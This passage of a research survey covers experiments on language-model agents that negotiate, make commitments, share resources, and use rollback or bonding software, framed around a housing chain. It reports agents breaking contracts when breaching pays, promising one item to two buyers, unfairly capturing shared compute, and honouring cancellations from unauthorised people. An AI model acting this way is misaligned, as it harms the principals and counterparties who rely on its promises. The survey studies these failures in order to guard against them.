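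Wei and colleagues first tried adding a paragraph explaining who may cancel a request. This raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 50% to 81%, but Qwen3.5-9B still carried out most promises it had been released from. They also tried a ledger in which the agent recorded its promises and any changes to them. With the ledger alone, four of the five models tested almost never carried out a promise after a valid cancellation. But all five dropped more promises that still stood, because they also recorded cancellations from people who had no right to make them. Using both worked better, and GPT-6 Luna's accuracy rose to 83%, from 49% with the paragraph alone. A shared record of a housing chain would similarly need a rule about whose messages can change it.

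Agents can lose track of a plan even without a third party to confuse them. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents shared a limited supply of materials, such as wood and stone, for their own projects. Each agent sent up to five messages, and then both placed orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply, neither earned anything.

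Yao and colleagues used only problems that every model could solve alone when it had all the information. Pairs still ordered too much in 15.7% of rounds. This happened in 6.9% of rounds when both agents could get everything they wanted and in 24.7% when their goals conflicted most. Agents sometimes lost track of what they had agreed in earlier messages, or stuck with an early proposal after a better one had appeared. Most pairs recovered, and 83% of the rounds after a failure ended with a positive score.

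When goals conflicted most, pairs of the same model did worse than a mixed pair. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ordered too much in 30.0% of rounds and two copies of GPT-5 mini in 22.7%, compared with 10.6% for one of each. This counts against the suggestion by Hammond and colleagues that systems derived from one model may find it easier to reason about each other, at least in this game.

A penalty would have been a poor remedy for these mistakes, since both agents already lost everything when they ordered too much. It would probably help more if the agents restated the final plan and both confirmed it before either placed an order.

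### Contracts that agents write themselves

Agents can also write a contract and let software enforce it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called CT-Bench to see whether this helps. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each one. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so each may need the other to give up chips for some of its moves. A player can promise to do this and later refuse.

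Without contracts, agents failed to make, on average, 32% of the payments they had promised. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for a small Qwen3 model. The other models were GPT-4.1, Llama Maverick, Llama Scout and a larger Qwen3 model. Some of these failures were accidental, because a player could run out of chips before the payment was due.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before their first move. One version turned the agreement into code that transferred the chips when a player reached a listed square. Another kept the whole negotiation in plain language, and a separate model read it at each turn to decide whether it covered the move.

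On the most relevant boards, neither player could finish without the other's chips. Both players finished in 61% of these games without a contract, in 79% with a contract in code, and in only 46% with one in plain language. The plain-language contracts were enforceable too, so enforcement alone wasn't enough to help both players finish.

The difference seems to come from what the agents did after signing. Each player needed two chips from the other on these boards, but both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the players still had to help each other outside the contract. They agreed to such help 1.4 times per game when the contract was in code and 0.7 times when it was in plain language. They were also more likely to cite the contract as their reason for turning down a further deal when it was in plain language, so they apparently relied on it to provide more than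 it did.

On boards where only one player needed help, contracts written in code raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but did not significantly raise the stronger player's. In practice, a strong party might therefore refuse to sign unless the weaker one paid it to.

CT-Bench shows that automatic enforcement can improve cooperation, but not that contracts make agents more trustworthy, because the software moved the chips whether or not the agent would still have handed them over. Its contracts also covered only chips, which software can transfer, whereas a catering contract would depend on the caterer to cook.

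### From one game to a chain

With these breach rates, the formula for a chain's chance of success gives very different results depending on what counts as a failure. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of its games but kept to it in 83% of its turns. In a chain of four links, a 10% success rate per link implies one success in 10,000 attempts, while an 83% rate implies almost one in two. Neither rate is the right one to use, because a breach doesn't always disrupt the other contracts. A customer that withholds its last payment has broken the contract, but the caterer has already delivered all the food, and whether anyone else suffers depends on what the caterer meant to do with the money.

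Breach rates also depend on the instructions and the setting. Sajja and colleagues reran one of the most uncertain versions of their game as a hotel-cleaning contract, multiplying all amounts of money by 100 and changing nothing else. Claude Opus 5's breach rate, averaged over both roles and several kinds of partner, rose from 32% to 44%, although a change of story should not matter to an agent that only calculates its profit.

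The formula also assumes that links fail independently, but agents react to one another. When ContractSim replaced the honest partner with one that broke the contract immediately, the agents stopped performing too in at least 89% of cases. Stopping protects an agent's principal from a cheating partner, but in a chain of contracts it could pass the failure on to the next link.

The stakes in a chain also differ, and it is unclear whether they would raise or lower the rate. GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing by keeping the last payment, because it already had its food, whereas Bill would lose Carol's house if he refused to pay for it. But Bill's agent withdrew because of a better offer, and nobody in ContractSim offered the customer a cheaper caterer halfway through.

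The models also change quickly. The newest one in these experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol, was much better than small models at avoiding empty promises but still dropped a promise when the wrong person asked it to. Its tests did not include a profit for breaking its word. The newest models tested with such a profit were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. A breach rate suitable for the formula would have to come from agents that can receive better offers, stand to lose their own purchase if they leave, and know what penalty they would pay.

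## Experiments on language-model agents whose choices affect one another

When a customer in ContractSim withheld its last payment, only the caterer lost, but in a chain of contracts, one agent's choice changes what several others can do. No published experiment appears to have put language-model agents in a chain of separate contracts like Bill's, but researchers have tested them in groups where one agent's move affects the rest. In these experiments, agents got stuck waiting for one another, withdrew because they expected others to, and turned small changes in demand into large ones. Most of the groups shared objects or a pool of money, so only some of the results apply to contracts.

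### Five agents and five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests deadlock with a classic puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both adjacent forks to eat, and puts them back afterwards. At each step it can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. If all five take their left fork at once, each holds one fork and waits for a neighbour who is also waiting. The benchmark counts the game as deadlocked as soon as this happens, although an agent could still put its fork down.

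The agents had no conflict of interest. Their instructions explained what a deadlock was and told them to avoid it, to eat as many meals as possible as a group, and to share the meals fairly. In each game, all five agents ran on the same model and could not send messages. Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran 20 or 30 games for each entry in the table, and the intervals show the range of true rates consistent with results from so few games.

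| Agents | Deadlock, all acting at once | 95% interval | Deadlock, acting in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 11.2–46.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 34.2–74.2% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 48.1–85.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% | 0% |

Four of the five models did worse than chance. GPT-5.2's interval overlaps the one for random moves, so it may not have. Five copies of one model, reading the same instructions, often all reach for the same side at once, which random players rarely do. Their shared model and instructions are a common cause of failure. The experiment did not test groups that mixed different models, which might have deadlocked less.

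Acting in turn should help, because each agent can see what the previous one has taken. It eliminated deadlock in the sample for three of the five models, although 20 games without a deadlock are consistent with a true rate of up to 16%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 had games that ran out of time with no agent getting two forks or releasing one, which the benchmark also counts as deadlock. About 36% of Claude's actions in its deadlocked games were waits, compared with 11% of Gemini's in its successful ones.

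### What ended the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often.

| Change for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Deadlock | 95% interval | Meals per step, whole table |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% | 70.3–94.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0–16.1% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6% | 0.53 |
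| A fixed order for taking forks | 0% | 0–16.1% | 0.73 |
| An instruction to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% | 0–16.1% | 0.28 |
| An instruction to predict the neighbours' moves | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6% | 0.59 |
| A record of the last three steps | 85.0% | 64.0–94.8% | 0.15 |

One round of messages barely helped. After it, all five agents can know that everyone plans to take the left fork, but they must then act simultaneously, and all five may switch to the right. With three rounds, they can see how the others have changed their plans and settle who will go first. The agents did what they had announced about three-quarters of the time. The extra rounds required four to five times as many calls to the model.

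The fixed order produced the most meals and added no overhead. Even-numbered agents took their right fork first and odd-numbered agents their left, so some neighbours reached for the same fork. The one who missed it held nothing while waiting, which left a fork free for another agent. But the same agents did well every time. On a fairness scale where 1 means equal shares, the fixed order scored 0.41 and three rounds of messages scored 0.69.

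A rule about who moves first should carry over to contracts fairly well, because agents that each refuse to sign first are in the same kind of circular deadlock. English solicitors already break such deadlocks with staggered deadlines. The results also suggest that agents in a chain need to exchange messages several times before anyone commits, although the evidence for three rounds comes from one model that is now much weaker than the best models.

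With ten agents and ten forks, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% and Llama's from 77% to 17%. The group deadlocks only when every agent gets stuck at once, which becomes less likely as the group grows. This effect probably does not carry over to chains of contracts, because a chain can fail when any one contract does, which makes longer chains more fragile.

Instructions worked at the table because every agent wanted the same outcome, but they work less well when an agent can gain at the others' expense. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that compete for a small supply of cheap computing time and can pay to move up the queue. Some agents repeatedly captured the cheap slots and left others with unfinished jobs. Across the paper's experiments on competing agents, warnings to behave fairly were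 often not enough to stop unfair behaviour when it still benefited the agent and no rule prevented it. An instruction might therefore get Bill's agent to sign in the right order without stopping it from leaving for a cheaper house.

### Avoiding deadlock without eating

In a follow-up, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), the same researchers tested newer models. The agents took turns in a random order, and each game lasted five rounds. At tables of five, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of games, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. A small Qwen3 model deadlocked in 87%, and in 90% after the researchers trained it on the game. Taking turns therefore does not reliably prevent deadlock. The prompts and the rules for ending a game also differed from DPBench's, so the figures don't show whether newer models are better or worse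 than older ones.

Groups of Mistral-Small agents, a model with 24 billion parameters, deadlocked in only 17% of games but never ate a meal, while groups of Claude Opus 4.7 agents ate about 2.6 meals per game. The scoring formula gave one point for avoiding deadlock whether or not anyone ate, so Mistral-Small scored 0.83, while GPT-5.4 scored only 0.45 even though its groups ate about 1.4 meals per game.

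In tests of agents on linked contracts, a low failure rate is a good sign only if the agents also complete deals, because an agent that never commits to anything will never break a promise or block a chain of contracts.

### Leaving because others might

Besides deadlocking, where agents hold on while waiting for others, a group can fail because its members let go too soon. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, built a test called FRAIL around three such situations. They ran seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, through five games of each kind. As in DPBench, all the agents in a game ran on the same model.

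In the bank run, 15 agents each have about one unit of money in a bank. An agent that withdraws gets 1.00 back, and one that stays until the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank has little cash and must sell long-term investments at a loss to pay agents that withdraw early. Based on the published figures, it can survive about eight withdrawals but not nine. If nine agents withdraw, the remaining six would get roughly 0.82 each. An agent choosing between withdrawing now and staying to the end should therefore stay only if it thinks the bank has a better than 61% chance of surviving.

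In the debt game, eight lenders decide, as their loans fall due, whether to demand repayment or extend the loan by one round. The borrower's investments start to pay out in the fourth round. Until then, it can afford to repay one lender early, but not quite two.

In the crowdfunding game, a project needs 14 of 15 backers to pledge one unit each within nine rounds. Backers earn 15% if the project goes ahead, but they give up 3% interest a round while their money is in the pool. If the project never starts, they get their pledges back.

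Without any way to make commitments, the agents caused the bank to fail in 77% of games and the borrower to fail in 83%. They failed to start the crowdfunding project in only 23%, even though it could succeed with at most one holdout. A backer who hesitates in the first round can still pledge in the fourth, whereas money withdrawn from the bank has already forced a sale at a loss. In the debt game, 26 of the 29 failures came before the borrower's first investments paid out.

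This difference matters for linked contracts. Under atomic execution, parties make conditional promises and get their money back if too few others join, so early hesitation does little harm. If they perform one link at a time, an early exit can do irreversible damage.

The failure rates partly reflect how the agents gave their answers. Each agent stated a probability of leaving, from 0 to 100%, and the software drew the outcome. An agent that states 10% in each of the bank game's 12 rounds has a 72% chance of leaving at some point. If all 15 agents did so, about 11 would leave on average and the bank would usually fail, even though every agent strongly favoured staying in each round. Fu and colleagues have not yet tested a version in which agents choose directly. The bank game's instructions also reminded agents that heavy withdrawals may signal greater risk, which could have encouraged some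 to leave.

### Three kinds of commitment

Fu and colleagues compared three ways for agents to commit themselves:

- **Paid commitments.** The bank, borrower or project founder offers a payment to agents who promise to stay. Those who accept can't leave early, and they receive the payment only if the venture succeeds.
- **Central agreements.** The bank, borrower or founder asks for the same promise without paying for it. Agents who sign can leave after giving one round's notice.
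- **Coalitions.** The depositors, lenders or backers organise themselves. Members can see how much the others have committed and can vote to show the total to outsiders. They must give notice before leaving and can't rejoin.

The table gives the share of games that failed, out of 35 for each entry.

| Game | Early exits or holdouts it can survive | No commitments | Paid | Central agreement | Coalition |
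|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | About 8 of 15 | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 1 of 8 before the first investments pay out | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 1 of 15 | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Coalitions, central agreements and paid commitments all reduced failure in every type of game, but their ranking is less certain. In the bank run, coalitions beat central agreements by only one game out of 35, although their lead in the participants' total final value was larger. In debt rollover, central agreements beat coalitions by two games. In crowdfunding, paid commitments got the most projects started, but the projects started hardly any sooner than they did without commitments, so backers lost more in interest than under the other two schemes.

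Paid commitments worked worst in the bank and debt games. Each promised payment counts as a debt and brings the bank closer to insolvency, so banks made fewer offers. Depositors committed an average of 8.9 of the 15 units under paid commitments, 10.2 under central agreements and 11.9 in coalitions. A housing chain might have the same problem if Carol had to use money she needed for Dan's house to pay Bill to stay in the chain.

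The averages combine very different results from different models. Without commitments, DeepSeek saved the bank in all five games, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 Flash lost it in all five. With coalitions, Claude and GLM saved it every time, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so only once and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. Agents working for different households would probably run on different models, and FRAIL does not show how a mixed group would behave.

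### Why early promises helped

Games succeeded 82% of the time when agents had committed more than 45% of the money by the third round, and 37% of the time when they had committed 10% or less. Part of this gap may be due to differences between models, since models that commit early may also be less inclined to run.

Early promises help in two ways. First, they limit how much can be withdrawn. The bank fails only if more than about 8.5 of the 15 units leave, so once 6.5 units are committed to stay, it survives even if everyone else withdraws, provided that it has promised no extra payments. Coalitions had committed 6.35 units on average by the end of the first round. Second, early promises reassure depositors. Without commitments, the average stated chance of withdrawing rose towards 53%. With coalitions, it stayed near 20% even among agents that had not joined. Under a central agreement,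 one Claude depositor put its chance of leaving at 5% and gave the size of the committed total as a reason.

Both effects depend on enforcement. The simulator stopped agents from withdrawing their money once they had committed, and it certified the totals that agents showed one another, so agents could not lie about them. In Sajja and Zimmermann's experiment, agents often broke their contracts when nothing enforced them. FRAIL therefore shows how useful reliable promises are, but it does not show that agents would keep them. The commitments also gave agents more recent information than the public figures, which were a round old, and FRAIL does not separate the effect of this information from the effect of the promise.

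A bank can survive with fewer than half of its deposits left in place, but the chain of contracts between Ann, Bill, Carol and Dan needs every link, so binding two of the four households would still leave all three sales at risk. Binding some households would probably still reassure the others, as it does with bank depositors. If Carol's agent could trust Bill's promise, it would not need a reserve buyer. Timing should matter too, because the promise would not help if it came after Carol had found another buyer.

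### Small changes that grow along a supply chain

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) uses a supply chain, which has a first and a last party, unlike the fork table and the bank. A retailer buys from a distributor, the distributor from a factory, and the factory from a supplier that makes the raw product. A separate agent runs each company. It sees the company's own stock, cash and recent orders, and can post one public message per period. An order normally takes three periods to arrive.

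Chains like this tend to magnify changes in demand, which economists call the bullwhip effect. Suppose a shop keeps four weeks of expected sales in stock or on order. If weekly sales rise from 12 to 15 and the shop expects the rise to last, it needs 60 units instead of 48. It therefore orders 27, of which 15 replace what it sold and 12 build up its stock. That is 15 more than its usual order of 12. If its wholesaler follows the same rule, it raises its own order by 75, from 12 to 87.

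Amar measured this by dividing the variance of each company's orders by the variance of customer demand. Because variance is a squared measure, a ratio of 100 means orders typically swing ten times as much as demand. For comparison, one simple program ordered exactly what its customer had ordered, and another followed a textbook rule for keeping stock at a target level. Half the games included a fire that destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production for three periods.

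| Who ran the companies | Retailer | Supplier | Supplier, in games with a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that copies its customer's order | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Program with the textbook rule | 5.8 | 40.9 | 119.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 130.4 | 178.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 52.4 | 110.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 13.1 | 85.4 |

All three models magnified demand, with ratios at the supplier ranging from 13 to 179. The textbook rule also magnified demand, and at the supplier it did so more than GPT-6 Luna, so the magnification comes partly from the chain itself, not just from the language models. But DeepSeek magnified demand more than the textbook rule at every company, with and without a fire.

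The models' main mistake was ordering in bursts. DeepSeek and GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, ran down their stock and then bought a large batch, although the game charged no fixed cost for placing an order. Many of their public messages shared stock levels, orders or forecasts, but this did not prevent the swings. Companies can also negotiate the size of each order. In an early experiment with this approach, *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (2024), neighbouring agents usually settled on the average of the amounts they wanted.

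These figures can vary widely between runs. Amar ran some games twice with the same model, instructions and customer demand. In one of the GPT-6 Luna games with a fire, the supplier's ratio was 8.0 the first time and 134.2 the second. A chain that magnifies small changes in demand also magnifies small random differences in an agent's early decisions. The fire seemed to make the factory's ratio six times as high in the second set of games, but made almost no difference in the first. With only three demand patterns per condition, the experiment cannot show how a given model responds to a fire. In both runs, however, DeepSeek and GPT-6 Luna magnified changes in demand at every company more than the copying program did, and DeepSeek did worse than the textbook rule.

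In the first round of games, DeepSeek reached its output limit before finishing 22 of its 288 decisions. The software recorded each of these as an order of zero, which made DeepSeek's orders look more erratic than they were. Amar reran the games and counted such failures separately. The three models are small, and Amar set them to reason only briefly, so stronger agents might order more smoothly.

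The companies in MANGO Arena form a supply chain, but they have no binding delivery contracts. A company that cannot fill an order loses the sale but, unlike a factory in the supply-chain league, owes no penalty. Customers still received at least 94% of what they ordered in every game with language models, so the swings mostly cost the companies money. With binding contracts, the same swings could do more harm, because a supplier that had cut production after several weeks without orders might be unable to deliver a large order it had promised to fill. If one early choice can change the rest of a run, experiments on linked contracts need more than a handful of runs to estimate reliably how often a chain fails.

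### One tablet, two buyers

The closest thing to an experiment on linked contracts is a simulated second-hand market. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 100 agents trade phones, cameras and other goods for 30 simulated days. They ran three such markets, each on a different model, then used one of five models to run 20 of the agents in each market for another week. The platform does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so the seller can accept another offer for it.

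All five models promised the same item to more than one buyer. In one case, a GPT-5.5 agent promised its only tablet to two people. Under ordinary instructions, the five models made 71 such attempts across 1,457 agreed deals. Wang and colleagues then told the agents to complete at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three days. Attempts rose 51%, to 107, while deals rose only 32%. The new instructions did not call for breaking the rules, so time pressure apparently made the agents more careless or more willing to take the risk.

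Carol can buy a house only if her own sale goes through, whereas an agent that promises one tablet to two buyers can keep only one of those promises. Promising the same thing twice could still break a housing chain. If Carol's agent accepted offers from both Bill and a reserve buyer, one of them would lose a house, and so might the people who depended on that buyer. BazaarBench's agents can resell what they buy, but Wang and colleagues do not measure whether a buyer who doesn't receive an item then fails to deliver it to a customer of its own.

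It is easier to prevent sellers from promising an item twice than from withdrawing for gain. The platform could reserve an item as soon as its seller accepts an offer. These reservations would need to expire, and they would not prevent a seller from promising the same item on another platform.

### Contracts that put agents off trading

Ng and Shen (2026) tested a barter market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, and their results give a reason for caution about binding contracts. Each of 18 agents, all running on the older model DeepSeek-V3, could make one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two. In an ordinary trade, an agent could take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen compared this market with several alternatives. In one, agents could sign contracts with a penalty worth twice the benefit of one unit.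 In another, they could hand a trade to a neutral mediator, and if both sides did so, neither could cheat.

| | Average benefit per agent, first 50 rounds | Trades over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 318 | 12,563 |
| Penalty contracts | 271 | 2,717 |
| Mediator | 359 | 8,330 |

From round 51, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated, so the first 50 rounds give the cleaner comparison of the benefits. Even in those first rounds, agents did worse with penalty contracts than with no protection. They had to propose, review and sign each contract before trading, and many proposals were refused or went unanswered. The mediator required only one extra action and no fee.

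Over the whole run, agents broke 21% of the contracts that fell due, but that figure includes the programs built to cheat. Ng and Shen also ran each version of the market only once. Given the 17-fold differences in MANGO Arena, a single run is weak evidence that penalty contracts are worse than having none, although the large drop in trading is harder to attribute to chance.

The trades were independent, since each unit an agent consumed brought the same benefit whatever happened to its other trades. The extra steps would probably matter more in a housing chain, because one party's refusal to sign would hold up everyone else. The mediator also handled each trade separately, whereas Bill would need atomic execution across the whole chain.

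## Tests of software that holds or reverses agents' actions

An agent that makes several bookings for one trip needs atomic execution, as a housing chain does, because one booking may be useless without the others. Developers have built software that delays or undoes an agent's actions when part of a task fails, and some have tested it by deliberately making the agent's tools fail. Most of this software covers only a single operator's agents and tools.

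### Hold, reverse or block

Suppose Grace asks her agent to arrange a weekend away with her sister Ruth. The agent has to book a refundable flight, book a hotel that charges £40 to cancel, and email Ruth the dates. If either booking fails, Grace wants to call off the trip.

The software that runs the agent could hold the flight booking until the hotel has confirmed a room. If the hotel is full, there is then nothing to undo, but the airline may sell the seat or raise the price while the agent waits. Alternatively, the agent could book both at once and reverse the bookings if the trip falls through. Cancelling the flight is free, and cancelling the hotel costs £40.

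The software can't recall the email. A second email can correct it, but Ruth may already have acted on the first. The software therefore has to hold the email until both bookings are certain, and discard it if either fails.

### Undoing steps in a saga

A saga is a sequence of steps that each have a compensating action. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the idea in 1987 for long database jobs. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. The order can matter. If the hotel gave Grace a discount for flying with a partner airline, she might lose it if the agent cancelled the flight first, so the agent should cancel the hotel first.

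Other people can rely on a step before the software reverses it. Suppose Ruth's agent sees the hotel booking in a shared calendar and buys her a non-refundable £60 train ticket. If Grace's agent then cancels the hotel, Grace loses £40 and Ruth loses £60. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that when agents use one another's output, reversing one agent's step can invalidate what the others did next. Recovery software therefore needs to track who relied on what. It can do this for agents that share a log, but Grace's software has no record of Ruth's ticket.

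Bill's withdrawal would have the same effect. His software could cancel the purchase, get his deposit back and record the reversal as fully successful, even though Carol and Dan lost £27,000.

### How Atomix works

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe software that combines all three treatments. It would handle Grace's trip in four steps:

1. **Record.** A small piece of code called an adapter sits between the agent and each tool. It notes what the agent read, what each action may change and whether the action can be reversed. The flight and hotel bookings go through immediately. The adapter holds the email and tells the agent that it is in a queue.
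2. **Seal.** Once every booking request has finished, the software closes the list of actions. If the agent tries to add another, Atomix cancels the whole set.
3. **Check.** Atomix waits until all earlier work on the same bookings has finished. If that work changed something the agent had relied on, such as the flight time, Atomix cancels the set and the agent can start again with current information.
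4. **Settle.** If nothing is wrong, Atomix treats the bookings as final and sends the email. Otherwise it cancels the bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

Atomix also holds actions that are easy to delay, such as changes to a file on the operator's own computer.

Atomix cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen. If Grace's agent also had to email her employer, the first email might go out and the second fail permanently. Atomix could then only report which email it had sent. Mohammadi and colleagues note that no software built on ordinary tools can avoid this, because the tools would have to support something like two-phase commit.

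### What the Atomix tests found

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix against several alternatives. Checkpoint-and-replay saves the agent's progress and, after a failure, repeats the work from the last saved point. Try-Confirm-Cancel makes provisional reservations that the agent later confirms or cancels. The researchers wrote their own versions of these methods, so commercial products might perform differently.

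In the first test, GPT-4.1 carried out 30 customer-service tasks for a simulated online shop, and each tool call had a 30% chance of going wrong. Some calls failed outright, while others worked but never returned an answer. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicates or unfinished cancellations. The second test gave the software 500 chances to send an email it should have withheld because the task had failed. In the third test, which combined these problems, four simulated agents tried to cancel or change the same two orders.

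| Method | Clean success in the shop | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 | Clean runs in the combined test, 30% fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 | 65% |
| Checkpoint-and-replay | 53% | 200 | 25% |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 0–7% | 0 | 63% |
| Saga | 0–7% | 400 | 24% |
| No protection | 0–7% | 500 | 17% |

No alternative in the table matched Atomix in all three tests, but at least one came close in each. In the shop test, Atomix completed 17 tasks cleanly and checkpoint-and-replay completed 16. Try-Confirm-Cancel did about as well as Atomix in the other two tests, but it needed around 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

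The email tests used five reasons for cancelling a task, with 100 attempts for each. Sagas let wrong emails out for four of the five, which accounts for the 400. In practice, the rate of wrong emails would depend on how often each reason came up. The researchers also deliberately set a high fault rate, so the 57% is not an estimate of how often Atomix would succeed in normal use.

Atomix's protection depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 wrong emails. In a housing chain, someone would have to decide in advance whether "Carol tells her reserve buyer to look elsewhere" is reversible.

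Atomix does not span organisations that distrust one another. The prototype runs as a single program, and Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim that it works across several. One operator would have to run all four households' agents, and Bill's agent could bypass Atomix by contacting another seller through a tool with no adapter. Like Herlihy's swap protocol, Atomix would not stop Bill from withdrawing for gain.

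*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies a similar approach to data analysis. Its agent saves a step only after the step passes a set of checks, again within a single operator's workspace.

### When the facts change before the action

An agent can also make a sound decision that is wrong by the time it takes effect. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that checks stock levels, a supplier's certificate, the spending rules and a manager's approval before placing an order. If the certifier revokes the certificate while the agent is still reasoning, an ordinary database will accept the order anyway.

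He and Yu's software checks all these facts again and keeps them fixed until the database has saved the order. Their prototype caught every conflict they introduced and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per order. The software could work across organisations only if outsiders cooperated. The certifier would have to agree not to revoke the certificate during the final check, just as Bill's lender would have to keep its mortgage offer open until he had exchanged contracts.

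### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, handles most of the recovery from failed actions with ordinary code instead of the agent's language model. It logs each action the agent takes. When one fails, RAC retries it if the problem looks temporary, then prompts a language model for an alternative. If that also fails, RAC reverses the completed actions, undoing each one only after any actions that depended on it. It then reports what happened to the agent.

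To reverse a booking, RAC must identify the tool that cancels it. The developer can specify this, or the tool's description can. If neither does, RAC queries a language model.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent, an agent with instructions for recovering from failures, and SagaLLM, which uses a language model to plan a whole task and its compensating actions in advance. The table shows results for three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. Each method had three attempts, using the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

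| Task | Plain agent | Agent with instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs when machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Schedule jobs when machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book flights for three people when the third booking always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is closest to Grace's trip, because the agent has to cancel two good bookings when the third fails. RAC leads on this task by one attempt out of three. When the researchers repeated the task with the stronger model GPT-5.4, every method failed all three attempts. The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain, because Perera and colleagues had to repair its published code to make it run properly.

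Automatic reversal can also go wrong. In an extra run without its usual limits, SagaLLM kept making new plans for the permanently broken machines and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions. In a real market, cancellations on that scale could harm everyone who had relied on the bookings.

If RAC can't find a way to reverse an action, it treats the action as having had no side effects. It would therefore let Grace's agent email Ruth and then do nothing about the email when the trip fell through. RAC covers the agents that a developer has connected to it, and Perera and colleagues did not test it between organisations.

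### Money set aside for damage

In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose that whoever runs an agent should set money aside to pay for damage that software cannot reverse. Unlike Atomix and RAC, their system, Recourse, is meant for organisations that only partly trust one another.

Before the agent acts, its operator registers a contract that specifies the permitted action, how to repair any damage, which losses the bond covers, how to calculate the payment and what evidence a claim needs. The operator also places the bond in a smart contract, so the operator cannot refuse to pay later. If the action causes damage, the software first tries to repair it, and the bond pays only for any remaining covered losses.

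A claim with strong evidence, such as a record signed by the database provider, is paid automatically unless somebody challenges it. A challenger must put up a deposit and loses it if the claim is valid. Claims with weaker evidence go to an arbitrator. Recourse does not cover leaked data, irreversible transfers or damaged reputations, because nobody can reliably measure or limit those losses in advance.

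In one example, an agent that updates a database can cause a payout of at most $1,000 per claim, and its operator posts a $10,000 bond to cover several failures at once. In simulations, the bond fully covered bursts of eight simultaneous failures but fell short when there were 16.

At the same ratio, a firm that insured chains like Bill's against a loss of £27,000 each would need a bond of £270,000, enough to cover ten failed chains. If a fault in a shared model broke 100 chains at once, the bond would cover a tenth of the losses.

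Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the bond's effect in a simulation of database errors, counting each deleted row as one unit of harm. Uncompensated harm was 5,000 units with repairs but no bond, and 2,470 units with the bond. Slightly over half of this reduction came from letting fewer harmful actions go ahead, which cut total harm from 6,796 units to 5,464. Payouts from the bond covered the remaining 1,198 units, but only moved that loss from the customer to the operator.

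An ordinary escrow account run by one platform achieved exactly the same result. The advantage of Recourse is that no single company holds the money or decides who gets it, but the simulation didn't measure how much that is worth. The system also needs people to check claims. When nobody challenged inflated claims, losses were about five times as high.

Recourse has also not been tested with independent evidence. When the researchers connected it to real database and code-storage software, the operator's own programs signed all the records, so under the system's rules, claims based on them would have gone to arbitration.

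Recourse excludes downstream losses that have no agreed limit, so it would help Dan only if somebody had recorded and capped his loss before Bill's agent acted. Bill and Carol face the same difficulty when they set a withdrawal penalty.

### Limits on what agents can spend

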